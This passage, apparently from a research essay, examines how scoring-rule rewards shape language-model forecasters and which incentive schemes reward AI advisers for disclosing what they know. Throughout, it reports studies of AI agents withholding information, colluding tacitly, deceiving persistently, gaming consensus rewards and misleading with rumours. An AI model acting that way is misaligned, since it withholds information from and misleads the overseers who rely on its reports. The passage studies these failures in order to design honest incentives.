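If agents hold back to protect later profits, those trained to maximize later profits should hold back more. Tran and Yu tested this by training some models on current and future profit and others on current profit alone. When Qwen3-0.6B played against copies of itself in the high-noise market, it learned to submit the value in the prompt as its order under both kinds of training, so the reward for future profit doesn't explain that habit.

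The result changed when a model trained against a scripted rival that punished large orders by trading at twice the competitive level for the next three periods. By the end of training, models that took future profits into account triggered this punishment in at most about 1% of periods, compared with 4% to 11% for those that didn't. When Tran and Yu then paired a forward-looking model with a copy of itself, the two held back almost as much as a cartel would, although neither would have punished the other for cheating. Training for profit can therefore teach an agent to hold back if aggressive trading costs it money later. This restraint makes the price less informative, but the agent learned it to avoid retaliation, not to conceal what it knew.

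For speech, the evidence that profit is the cause is weaker still. Both of Galanis's prompts asked for profit, so they can't show how the agents would have written without that goal. Onyame and colleagues did vary the goal, and concealment didn't depend on an instruction to make money. Even among teams that they told to behave ethically, persistent deception occurred in 80% of runs under what they call existential pressure. (A second training method, in which a smaller honesty-trained model guides the larger one, cut this to 3%.)

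Like the studies of human traders, these experiments don't compare the two rewards directly. None of them gives two groups of agents the same lasting secret and trains one on trading profit and the other on a proper score, so an agent that held back what it knew might have done so under either reward.

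## What does a language model learn when a scoring rule is its reward?

The theorems about proper scoring rules concern a forecaster who already holds a belief and decides what to report. When a scoring rule is the reward in reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's forecast against what happened, without using any belief the model may hold. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to write better-scoring forecasts more often.

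*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. The model receives a question, such as whether US consumer prices will be at least 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, along with summaries of news published before a cutoff date. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability. The event is over by the time of training, so the program can score the forecast immediately, as long as nothing published after the cutoff reaches the model.

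On any one question, this reward favours overconfidence, because a forecast of 1 gets the best score if the event happened, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand. The right probability scores best only on average. For example, if the event happened in 80 of 100 questions that the model cannot tell apart, a forecast of 0.8 has the best average score. Training therefore pushes the model's output towards a frequency, but does not check whether the output matches a belief.

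### Comparing a forecast with its group

Scores on different questions aren't comparable, because a Brier loss of 0.2 is good for a coin toss and poor for a near-certainty. A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), handles this by having the model answer each question several times and rating each answer by how far its score is above or below the average for that question. Turtel and colleagues used eight answers per question.

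Subtracting the group's average score preserves the incentive, because an answer can't affect the other answers' scores. The average also includes the answer's own score, which in a group of eight shrinks the training signal to seven-eighths of its size but doesn't change its direction. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *ALPHABET* for groups of any size whose answers are based on the same evidence.

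The original GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and this step can change which forecast the training favours. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half of the model's answers say 0.8 while the other half say 0.9. With the Brier score counted so that higher is better, the training signals are:

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
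| 0.8, minus the group average | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| 0.9, minus the group average | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| 0.8, also divided by the spread | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| 0.9, also divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Without the division, training favours 0.8, because a forecast of 0.9 loses a lot when the event doesn't happen. The division removes the margin by which each answer won or lost, leaving only which answer came closer to the outcome, and 0.9 comes closer 80% of the time.

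Ye and colleagues give a formula for the probability that training then targets, extending Bereket and Leskovec's result for yes-or-no questions. The formula divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the scores under that outcome, then scales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the model learns as if the event had a 96% chance. If the model's answers cluster tightly around one value, the formula implies that the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. A model that correctly reports 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, would therefore move towards odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94. The target rises as the forecasts rise, so the model drifts towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

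Rewarding only the best answer in each group has a similar effect, because it recreates the winner-take-all contest among copies of one model. The highest forecast wins whenever the event happens and the lowest wins whenever it doesn't, so an accurate forecast in the middle of the group never wins.

Ye and colleagues tested the division by training the same model with and without it, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. With either reward, the division made the probabilities steadily worse on both scores, mostly because the forecasts became too extreme. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only how often it was correct would have missed the problem.

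Smaller details can interfere too. Developers often put a floor under the log score so that a confident mistake doesn't get an infinitely bad score. Ye and colleagues show that with a floor at a probability of 0.001, a forecaster who believes 0.0005 does best to report 0. Training also commonly includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it makes the model balance forecasting quality against staying close to the original.

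### Five proper rewards, five different forecasters

Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule as its reward. Everything else was the same, including the 7,076 training questions and the number of training steps. They then asked each copy 965 other questions, five times each. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across ten bins of forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

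| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five copies beat the original model. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, someone who knew only that rate and gave it as every answer would have scored 0.204. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the general point that a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much information a model draws from a question.

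Of the two Beta rules, Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight on errors around 0.5. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for a small error is about 1,300 times smaller when forecasting a 10% event than when forecasting a 50% event. The rule is still strictly proper, but at low probabilities it gives almost no extra reward for correcting a small error. Most of the events in this data didn't happen, so many of the correct probabilities were low. That probably explains why the Beta(8,8) copy was hardly better calibrated than the original model.

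The rest of the ranking is less certain, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one copy on each rule, and training involves chance. They later repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The Brier scores ranged from 0.164 to 0.167 after log training and from 0.164 to 0.168 after Brier training, with log training slightly better on average. Brier training's tiny lead in the table is therefore not evidence that it works better.

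One difference between the Brier-trained and log-trained copies remained after the repetition. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate three sources of forecasting error: a general tilt towards yes or no, random variation, and a failure to pick up information about the outcome. The Brier-trained copies picked up more information, while the log-trained copies varied less at random. So even when two proper rewards lead to about the same score, the resulting models may differ in how much information their forecasts reflect.

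### Finding evidence and reporting it

A forecaster can also score badly because it never found the relevant evidence. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, trains a model to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and then give probabilities. The model does this on several dates before each event is settled, each time seeing only what had appeared by that date.

They split the score that such a forecaster loses into two parts. The information gap is the loss from missing evidence in the archive, and the reporting gap is the loss from giving a probability other than the one supported by the evidence it found. Suppose the full archive would support 0.9 for half of a set of questions and 0.7 for the other half, but the articles the model found don't distinguish the two. Its best option is to report 0.8 for every question, which makes its Brier score 0.01 worse on average than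 that of a forecaster who had read everything. If it reports 0.7 for every question instead, the reporting gap adds another 0.01.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 1,028 events from Polymarket, with the Brier score as the main reward. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), about the same as that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. These scores use Brier's original scale, on which a forecast that gave every possible outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771. The trained model was still clearly worse than the crowd forecast.

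To see where the improvement came from, they saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that couldn't search.

| Reader | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
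| GLM-4.5-Air, after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did slightly better with the articles the trained model found, so the model had learned to search better. But most of the improvement came from how it turned articles into probabilities. The trained model using its own articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained model using its own, and changing only the reader accounted for about four-fifths of that. The trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so it had also learned to give more sensible probabilities when it had little information.

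The reporting gap measures how far a model's forecast is from what an ideal reader would conclude from the same articles. A model that misunderstands an article and honestly reports its mistaken conclusion therefore has a reporting gap, even though the name could suggest that the model knows the right number and states another.

Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, which reached only 0.668. In one version the model could also leave notes for its later forecasts, but these didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because they rewarded each forecast separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved later forecasts. This reward is myopic in the sense used for traders. It may fail to encourage useful notes, but it also gives the model no incentive to make one forecast worse in order to score better on a later one.

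### Scoring confidence in an answer

Most reinforcement learning on questions with a checkable answer pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model loses nothing under this reward by guessing or by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q as well and paid it

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

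The first term, which rewards correctness, is essential. If the Brier term were the whole reward, a model whose best answer was 60% likely to be correct would earn −0.24 on average by giving that answer and stating 60% confidence. It could earn a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding the correctness term raises the honest answer's expected reward to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate mistake at 0. With the log score in place of the Brier score, the deliberate mistake would again be the better choice, because it would still earn 0 while the honest answer would earn 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, on average.

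Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
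| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term made the model's confidence far more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the benefit came from having the model write about its uncertainty before giving a number. But asking the correctness-trained model to do the same lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the effect came from the reward. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

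### Accuracy and profit

A developer could instead judge forecasting models by the money they make. Under a market scoring rule, the profit from a single trade equals the improvement in the score, so the two measures agree. They can disagree on exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders accept each other's offers.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, a price of 0.5 and a model that says 0.9. The model is much further from the truth than the price is. In the Brier market it would buy 0.8 of a contract at an average price of 0.70 and expect to lose 0.08. On an exchange with enough sellers at 0.50, it could buy the same amount at that price and expect to gain 0.08. In general, a trader who buys 2(f − m) contracts at a fixed price m, where f is its forecast and t the true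 probability, has an expected profit of

(m − t)² − (f − t)² + (f − m)².

The first two terms are the forecast's advantage in accuracy over the price. The last is a bonus for disagreeing with a price that doesn't move. In the Brier market, the price impact would cancel this bonus exactly. A model trained on this profit would learn to exaggerate, because the profit simplifies to 2(f − m)(t − m), which grows with f without limit whenever t is above m.

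Accurate forecasts can lose money as well. In another example from Gu and colleagues, three outcomes have true probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80, 10 and 10 cents, while a model forecasts 64%, 32% and 4%. The model is slightly more accurate than the market. But if it follows the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, and spreads a dollar over the outcomes in proportion to its forecast, it gets back only 72 cents on average. Gu and colleagues prove that for each proper scoring rule, there is a way to size bets so that a forecast the rule scores as more accurate than the market's has a positive expected profit, provided the trades don't move the price much.

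Fees further increase the gap between belief and price that a model needs to profit from a trade. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for accepting an existing offer as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A model that correctly puts the probability at 51% is more accurate than a 50-cent price but loses 0.75 cents on average on each contract it buys.

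Arora and Malpani replayed trading in four Kalshi events. A small, old language model lost $111, whereas a program that traded at random lost $5. But the language model traded 25 times as many contracts and lost slightly less per contract (5.3 cents against 6.2). Four events are too few to rank traders, but they show that trading volume can dominate the result.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, gave each of six models $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six made a loss.

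| Model | Winning share of positions held to the end | Return after 34 days | Return after 57 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 51.9% | −4.4% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −25.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −25.3% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −26.8% | −30.8% |

GLM-4.7 had the best return despite winning less than a third of the positions it held to the end. Grok 4.20 would have finished with a 15.5% profit if the contest had ended on 6 February, but on 11 February it lost 9% of its account in a few hours when several related bets went wrong together. The timing of sales also mattered, since the models sold at least half of their positions before the outcome and usually did worse on those than on the ones they kept.

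The share of winning bets isn't a good measure of accuracy either, because a trader who wins 30% of the time can still profit if the contracts cost 20 cents. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their results can't separate poor forecasting from poor trading. The results also can't show much about forecasting in general, because 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather. On Polymarket, where the models chose their own markets, the same six lost only 1.1% on average, including one that made no trades.

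Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, argue that profit depends on timing, position size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. They propose subtracting the model's Brier score from the market price's score on the same questions. This measure is still strictly proper, and a model that copies the price gets zero. But they calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 settled questions, and detecting 0.01 takes about four times as many.

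Profit tracks accuracy more closely when everyone uses the same trading rule. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) ranks forecasters of the 2024 US elections by what an investor would have earned by trading on their probabilities. For the national race and the battleground states, this ranking matched the ranking by Brier score. In contests where the forecasters agreed with the market, the investor staked little and the returns were close to zero, so profit barely distinguished the forecasters.

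### What calibration leaves open

A forecaster is calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Suppose half of a company's products pass a test and 90% of those launch on time, while the other half fail it and 50% of those launch on time. A model given the test results is calibrated if it reports 0.9 for products that passed and 0.5 for products that failed, but it is also calibrated if it reports 0.7 for every product.

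The Brier score gives the two models different average losses, 0.17 and 0.21. Training on it therefore discourages a model from withholding what it knows, at least when the model has no other incentive. But someone who sees only the second model's record can't tell whether the model withheld the test results or never had them.

A good score doesn't show that the model reports what it represents internally either. Damani and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as input, to predict whether the answers of a model rewarded for correctness were right. On mathematics problems, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65% of the time. The model's stated confidence did so only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. The model's internal state therefore contained information about whether its answers were right that its stated confidence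 didn't convey.

The stated confidence of the model with the Brier reward reached 67%, so the reward seems to have brought some of this information out. But Damani and colleagues applied their probe only to the model without the Brier reward, so the comparison can't show whether the model with the reward had internal information that it didn't state. When that model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question on different attempts, its confidence in these incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%, which makes it hard to treat the numbers as reports of a single settled belief.

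A report that doesn't match the model's internal state isn't always dishonest. A model might form estimates that are too extreme and learn from its scores to tone them down before answering, as a person who knew they were overconfident might. It is more worrying if a model matches its reports to its estimates only because doing so has always earned the most reward. The engineer who gains k times the published probability will report p + k/2, which equals p when k is zero. On questions where the model has nothing to gain from the published number, it would look exactly like one that reports p whatever the stakes. Turtel, Ye, Damani and their colleagues never made the reward depend on the published number in this way, so we can't tell the two kinds of model apart from a good record in that training.

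### A test with something to gain

An experiment could separate them by giving a score-trained model evidence whose implications the experimenters can calculate, such as readings from sensors with known error rates. They would first train a probe to read the model's probability estimate on questions with no stake. They would also need to check that changing this internal estimate changes the forecast, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

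Next, the model would forecast the same questions with the same evidence, but now with a stake in the published number. In half of the cases it would gain from a high forecast and in the other half from a low one. The comparison could come out in several ways:

| Forecast | Probe's reading | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow the stake | Doesn't follow the stake | The model reports its estimate, at least for stakes of this kind and size |
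| Follows the stake | Doesn't follow the stake | The model misreports |
| Follows the stake | Follows the stake | The stake has changed the estimate itself, or the probe is reading the planned answer |

To settle the last case, the experimenters could train the probe partly on questions where they told the model to state a wrong number, so that its estimate and its planned answer differed. They could also offer the model private choices like those in Healy's list. If it publishes 0.9 but would rather have an 85% chance of a prize than win that prize if the event happens, it is acting on a lower estimate than it published.

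Small distortions would take many trials to find. With k at 0.02, the best exaggeration is one percentage point in either direction. If repeated forecasts of the same question have a standard deviation of ten points, the experiment would need about 400 pairs of forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The experimenters should describe the stake in the prompt before making it part of any reward. A model trained for long enough with the stake in its reward should learn to exaggerate, because exaggerating then earns more reward. Its forecasts before that training would show whether it had learned to report its estimate or only to get a high score.

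## How could an AI forecaster or adviser be rewarded for telling what it knows?

Suppose an investment fund uses one AI system both to trade for one of its portfolios and to advise the people who manage the others. A contract that pays $1 if a certain merger goes through costs 50 cents, and the price rises by a cent for every 1,000 contracts that anyone buys. The AI has pieced together evidence that nobody else has, and it puts the probability of the merger at 0.8.

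If the AI trades before it advises, it can buy 30,000 contracts at an average of 65 cents as the price climbs to 80 cents, and it expects to make $4,500. If it advises first and the managers buy 10,000 contracts, the price is 60 cents when the AI starts buying. It then buys 20,000 at an average of 70 cents and expects to make $2,000. A developer who trains the AI on its own portfolio's profit therefore rewards it for keeping quiet until it has finished buying. After that, if it can sell the contracts before the merger is settled, it gains from overstating the probability, like the forecaster who reported p + k/2.

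The managers would earn the missing $2,500, so the fund's total expected profit is $4,500 either way. The AI has a reason to hide the evidence from them because of how the fund measures the AI's success, and the fund can change that measure.

### Separating advice from trading

The simplest change is to use separate systems for advising and trading, and to reward the adviser with a proper score on its forecasts and the trader for its profit. The adviser then has no trading profit to lose when it reports a forecast and the managers move the price. The two systems must also be trained separately, because a single model trained on both rewards could still learn to conceal what it knows to protect its profit.

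The trader still has a reason to hide whatever it finds out by itself. The fund can order it to share its evidence but must rely on monitoring to enforce the order, because the trader is rewarded more for staying silent.

*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) suggests that forecasting sites could have some people gather information while others make the forecasts and vote for the information that helped them. The forecasters would not be competing with the gatherers, so they would have no reason to withhold credit.

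*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar division into a payment scheme. Experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who makes a forecast after each report and receives a log score for it. Each expert receives the improvement in the supervisor's score that follows their report. This is a market scoring rule, except that the supervisor posts the forecasts.

They prove that experts paid this way will give a number and no explanation. Writing an explanation takes effort, and a supervisor who trusts the expert will adopt the number with or without it. To get explanations, the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any number that comes without one.

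Explanations are valuable because they show where the experts' evidence overlaps. Suppose the correlation between any two experts' evidence is 0.5. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, two experts who give only numbers count as 1.33 independent experts, measured by how much they shift the odds on average, while two who explain their numbers count as 1.5. Experts who give only numbers never count as more than two independent experts, however many there are. With explanations, the limit can be higher if additional experts keep contributing enough new evidence.

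An expert could still attach a false explanation that fits its true number and be paid the same. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest adding a share of the supervisor's later scores to the expert's pay, because only the true explanation lets later experts avoid counting the same evidence twice. All this rests on proofs about experts who report once and have no outside stake, so the proofs don't cover the fund's trader, which can return to the market tomorrow.

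### Rewarding each step on its own

A fund that wants one system to both advise and trade could reward each step separately. The AI would get a score for its advice and a reward for the profit on each trade. Training would never credit the advice with profits the AI made later by withholding what it knew.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current and future rewards together. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains the agent only on the immediate reward for each action. The first trade in the engineer's bluff would then count as a loss of 0.07, whatever it made possible later, and the agent would learn to avoid it.

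The effect of myopia depends largely on what counts as a step. If the fund rewards the AI once a day, the AI can still trade in the morning and advise in the afternoon. A myopic trader would also still hold back in a single auction, as Kyle's insider did. In the fund's market, though, the trader pays the current price for each contract, so a myopic trader would keep buying until the price reached 80 cents.

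The main drawback of a myopic reward is that the AI loses its reason to plan. Reading dull filings today may only help next week, and the reward gives no credit for that. Ye and colleagues suspected this was why their forecasting model's notes to itself didn't help. *MONA* adds an overseer's approval to the reward, based on how useful the overseer expects each step to be later. The foresight then comes from the overseer, so if a fund's overseer can't tell which filings will matter, the AI won't learn to read the right ones.

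### A market in arguments

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their scheme with a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, which relies on myopia to get arguments out of an AI. Hubinger's proposal uses two models, which I will call the predictor and the arguer.

The predictor forecasts how likely a person is to answer yes to a question after hearing everything relevant. The arguer then writes whatever argument will move that forecast furthest. The predictor revises its forecast, the arguer tries again, and after several rounds the person reads all the arguments and answers. Training rewards the predictor for forecasting that answer and the arguer for each change it causes in the forecast. The developer then discards the arguer and keeps the predictor. If its forecast has become stable, no remaining argument should change it.

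In the merger example, suppose the arguer can present its evidence, which would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, or a misleading rumour, which would move it to 0.3. Like the bluffing trader, an arguer that maximises its total reward starts with the rumour and then refutes it, which moves the forecast by a total of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 instead of 0.3. A myopic arguer starts with the evidence because that produces the larger immediate movement. But if the rumour could move the forecast to 0.1, even a myopic arguer would start with the rumour and refute it in the next round.

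Critics raised several objections when Hubinger published the idea. One was that a stable opinion can be wrong, because people may find a false argument more convincing than any true reply. Hubinger agreed that this could happen. Another was that some questions are too big for a person to check, such as the sum of a long list when the person can add only two numbers at a time. Hubinger answered that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers for each half of the list. The critic replied that the person would then be trusting answers they couldn't check, and that outside arithmetic such arguments might be circular.

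The same critic doubted that training would settle on the truth. In the critic's example, a person estimates the number of heads in a row of flipped coins, inspecting one coin at a time and counting each unseen coin as half a head. An arguer that reveals a random coin always moves the estimate by half a head. If the predictor gave the correct total from the start, the arguer would earn nothing, so it earns more by keeping its choice of coin unpredictable. Hubinger replied that an arguer that takes account of how its habits shape the predictor isn't myopic in the sense he intended. He also accepted that a myopic reward doesn't guarantee a myopic model.

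Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested the procedure on 16 language models and five sets of questions with known answers. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and they compared its last answer with its first. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Average gains were 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models and mostly 1 to 5 for the GPT and Llama models, whose average accuracy fell slightly on questions about justice.

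These experiments show that arguing with itself often helps a model, but they barely test the incentive. Gho and colleagues prompted the models and didn't train them on either reward. The same model played both roles, so the arguer had no private evidence to reveal or hide. The comparison with a single first answer also can't separate the effect of the market from the effect of extra thinking.

### Paying a group for its joint forecast

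The fund could also reward its AI for the combined profit of all the portfolios. That profit is $4,500 whether the AI or the managers buy, so the AI would have no reason to withhold the evidence from the managers. It would still have a reason to withhold the evidence from everyone outside the fund.

*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* proposes paying a chosen group of forecasters according to the Brier score of their joint forecasts. Members then gain by sharing evidence, but each may leave the work to the others. Suppose three agents equally share a reward of $100,000 times any reduction in the group's Brier loss, and one of them could spend $1,200 on research that would reduce the loss by 0.03. The group would receive $3,000, but the agent that did the research would get only $1,000 of it and end up $200 worse off.

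Paying all three the full $3,000 would fix this but triple the cost. In training, a reward is only a number, so a developer can give every agent the full joint score without spending more money. But the agents still have to learn which of their actions earned it, and an agent that did nothing gets the same reward as the others when they succeed. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in training groups of language models.

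One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made to the group's result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares that result with what the group would have achieved without the agent. In mathematics tests with pairs of agents, one thinking and the other solving, the method often improved results, though the gains varied between models and question sets.

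Credit of this kind can miss contributions when evidence overlaps. If two agents both hold the merger evidence, removing either one leaves the forecast at 0.8, so neither gets credit for the 0.09 reduction in Brier loss. The Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined the group, would give each of them 0.045. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* mentions this option but calls it tricky. The comparison must also remove whatever an agent has told the others. Otherwise, sharing evidence lowers the agent's measured contribution, which again gives it a reason to stay silent.

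### When nobody will learn the answer

The fund may want to know whether a company's accounts are misleading, but it may never find out. It could ask two AI reviewers and compare their reports. Suppose 5% of companies have misleading accounts, and each reviewer finds a problem in 80% of misleading accounts and 10% of honest ones.

Rewarding the reviewers for agreeing with each other would not get them to report the problems they find. Most of those problems are false alarms, so a reviewer that finds one should expect the other reviewer to find one only 31% of the time. It can therefore expect a larger reward for reporting that the accounts are fine.

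Peer prediction, which takes its name from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, instead treats each reviewer's report as a forecast of the other's. If a reviewer reports a problem, the fund scores it as if it had forecast a 31% chance that the other would report one too. If it reports no problem, the fund uses 11%. When the other reviewer is honest, these are the correct probabilities given what the first reviewer saw, so it does best under the Brier score by reporting what it saw.

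But if the other reviewer always reports that the accounts are fine, the best reply is to do the same. In this example, honest reviewers have an average Brier loss of 0.112 and reviewers that always say "fine" have a loss of 0.012, so reviewers would earn more by never opening the accounts.

People responded to such incentives in a 2014 experiment on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, where participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than under peer prediction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants about the truthful equilibrium, though a real sponsor would.

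Training can also teach a language model to withhold an answer it has worked out. Developers sometimes reward a model for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts, which requires no answer key. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained this way that learned to answer "0" to science questions whatever they asked. On one question, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its written reasoning but gave "0" as its final answer, and it received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

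*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found brief improvement followed by collapse. Checking a model's answers against its answers to rephrased versions of the questions made training more stable. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without an answer key works.

Better formulas can ensure that a constant answer earns no reward. One multiplies how often both reviewers report a problem by how often neither does, then subtracts the product of how often each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs. The result is about 0.023 for the honest reviewers above, and exactly zero if either reviewer always gives the same answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) bases a reward for language models on the square of this quantity, which makes truthfulness the best strategy, except that a reviewer that always swaps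 "problem" and "fine" scores just as well. The fund would need some other way to tell whether a reviewer was swapping them.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to written answers. They used a weak language model to estimate how likely one participant's answer was, first without and then with another participant's answer to read. The second participant earned

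log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

If reading a model's answer doubles the probability, the model earns a score of ln 2, or 0.69. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy without an answer key, even though the weak model had only 135 million parameters.

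Weaker judges often worked better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a judge that can't solve the problem alone relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage and earns a lower score. The method also worked much better in some subjects than others, with a correlation across topics between average score and accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

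Their proofs cover a participant that deceives alone. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter judge, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller judge was less susceptible to the deception. The effect of having several deceptive participants matters for the fund because reviewers built from the same model are likely to share a habit without agreeing on it.

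### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also reward forecasters when no one can verify the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives a market scoring rule payment that uses the final forecast in place of the outcome.

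The final forecaster has seen the most information, so their forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. An early forecaster could try to mislead later ones, but the influence of a misleading report fades if enough of them have evidence of their own. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their signals are independent given the truth, which is also the condition under which an ordinary log-score market makes traders honest.

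If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything, so forecasters have no reason to agree to do that. Other agreements could still pay. If the market opens at 0.5 and every forecaster follows a policy of reporting 0.99 whatever the evidence, the first one earns 0.64 and the rest earn nothing. Strangers would struggle to arrange this, but copies of one AI might not, because they already share a policy.

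*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of such markets and compares them to a bubble without fundamental value. When some scientific replications ran late, researchers settled a market on their results at its final prices, which had predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected the replication results to settle the market, so this is weak evidence of how traders would behave if they knew that only prices counted.

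Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, attach a public chat to a self-resolving market. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money. The market closes after a set period without trades, and a random draw then picks the winning side, with each side's chance of winning equal to its final price. The organisers invite participants to trade as if the truth would settle the market and to post their evidence after they enter.

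Suppose the fund runs such a market on whether the accounts are misleading. The price is 50 cents, and an AI holds a document that would persuade everyone to put the probability at 0.8. It buys 1,000 contracts and then posts the document. The other traders push the price to 80 cents, so each contract now has an 80% chance of paying $1, and the AI expects to gain $300 in play money. If it withholds the document, the others will bring the price back to 50 cents and it will expect to gain nothing. The AI therefore makes its trading profit by disclosing what it knows, whereas the insider in Kyle's market can profit without disclosing anything because the announcement will reveal the value anyway.

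The chat also helps traders combine evidence that probabilities alone would leave unclear. Osipov and Osipov imagine three equally likely explanations. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of 1/2. If they share only their probabilities, they may stay at 1/2 or reach certainty, depending on whether they think they have ruled out the same explanation. In an earlier experiment they cite, by Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer, traders with private clues failed to combine them in half the cases, but the price was right every time when all the clues were public.

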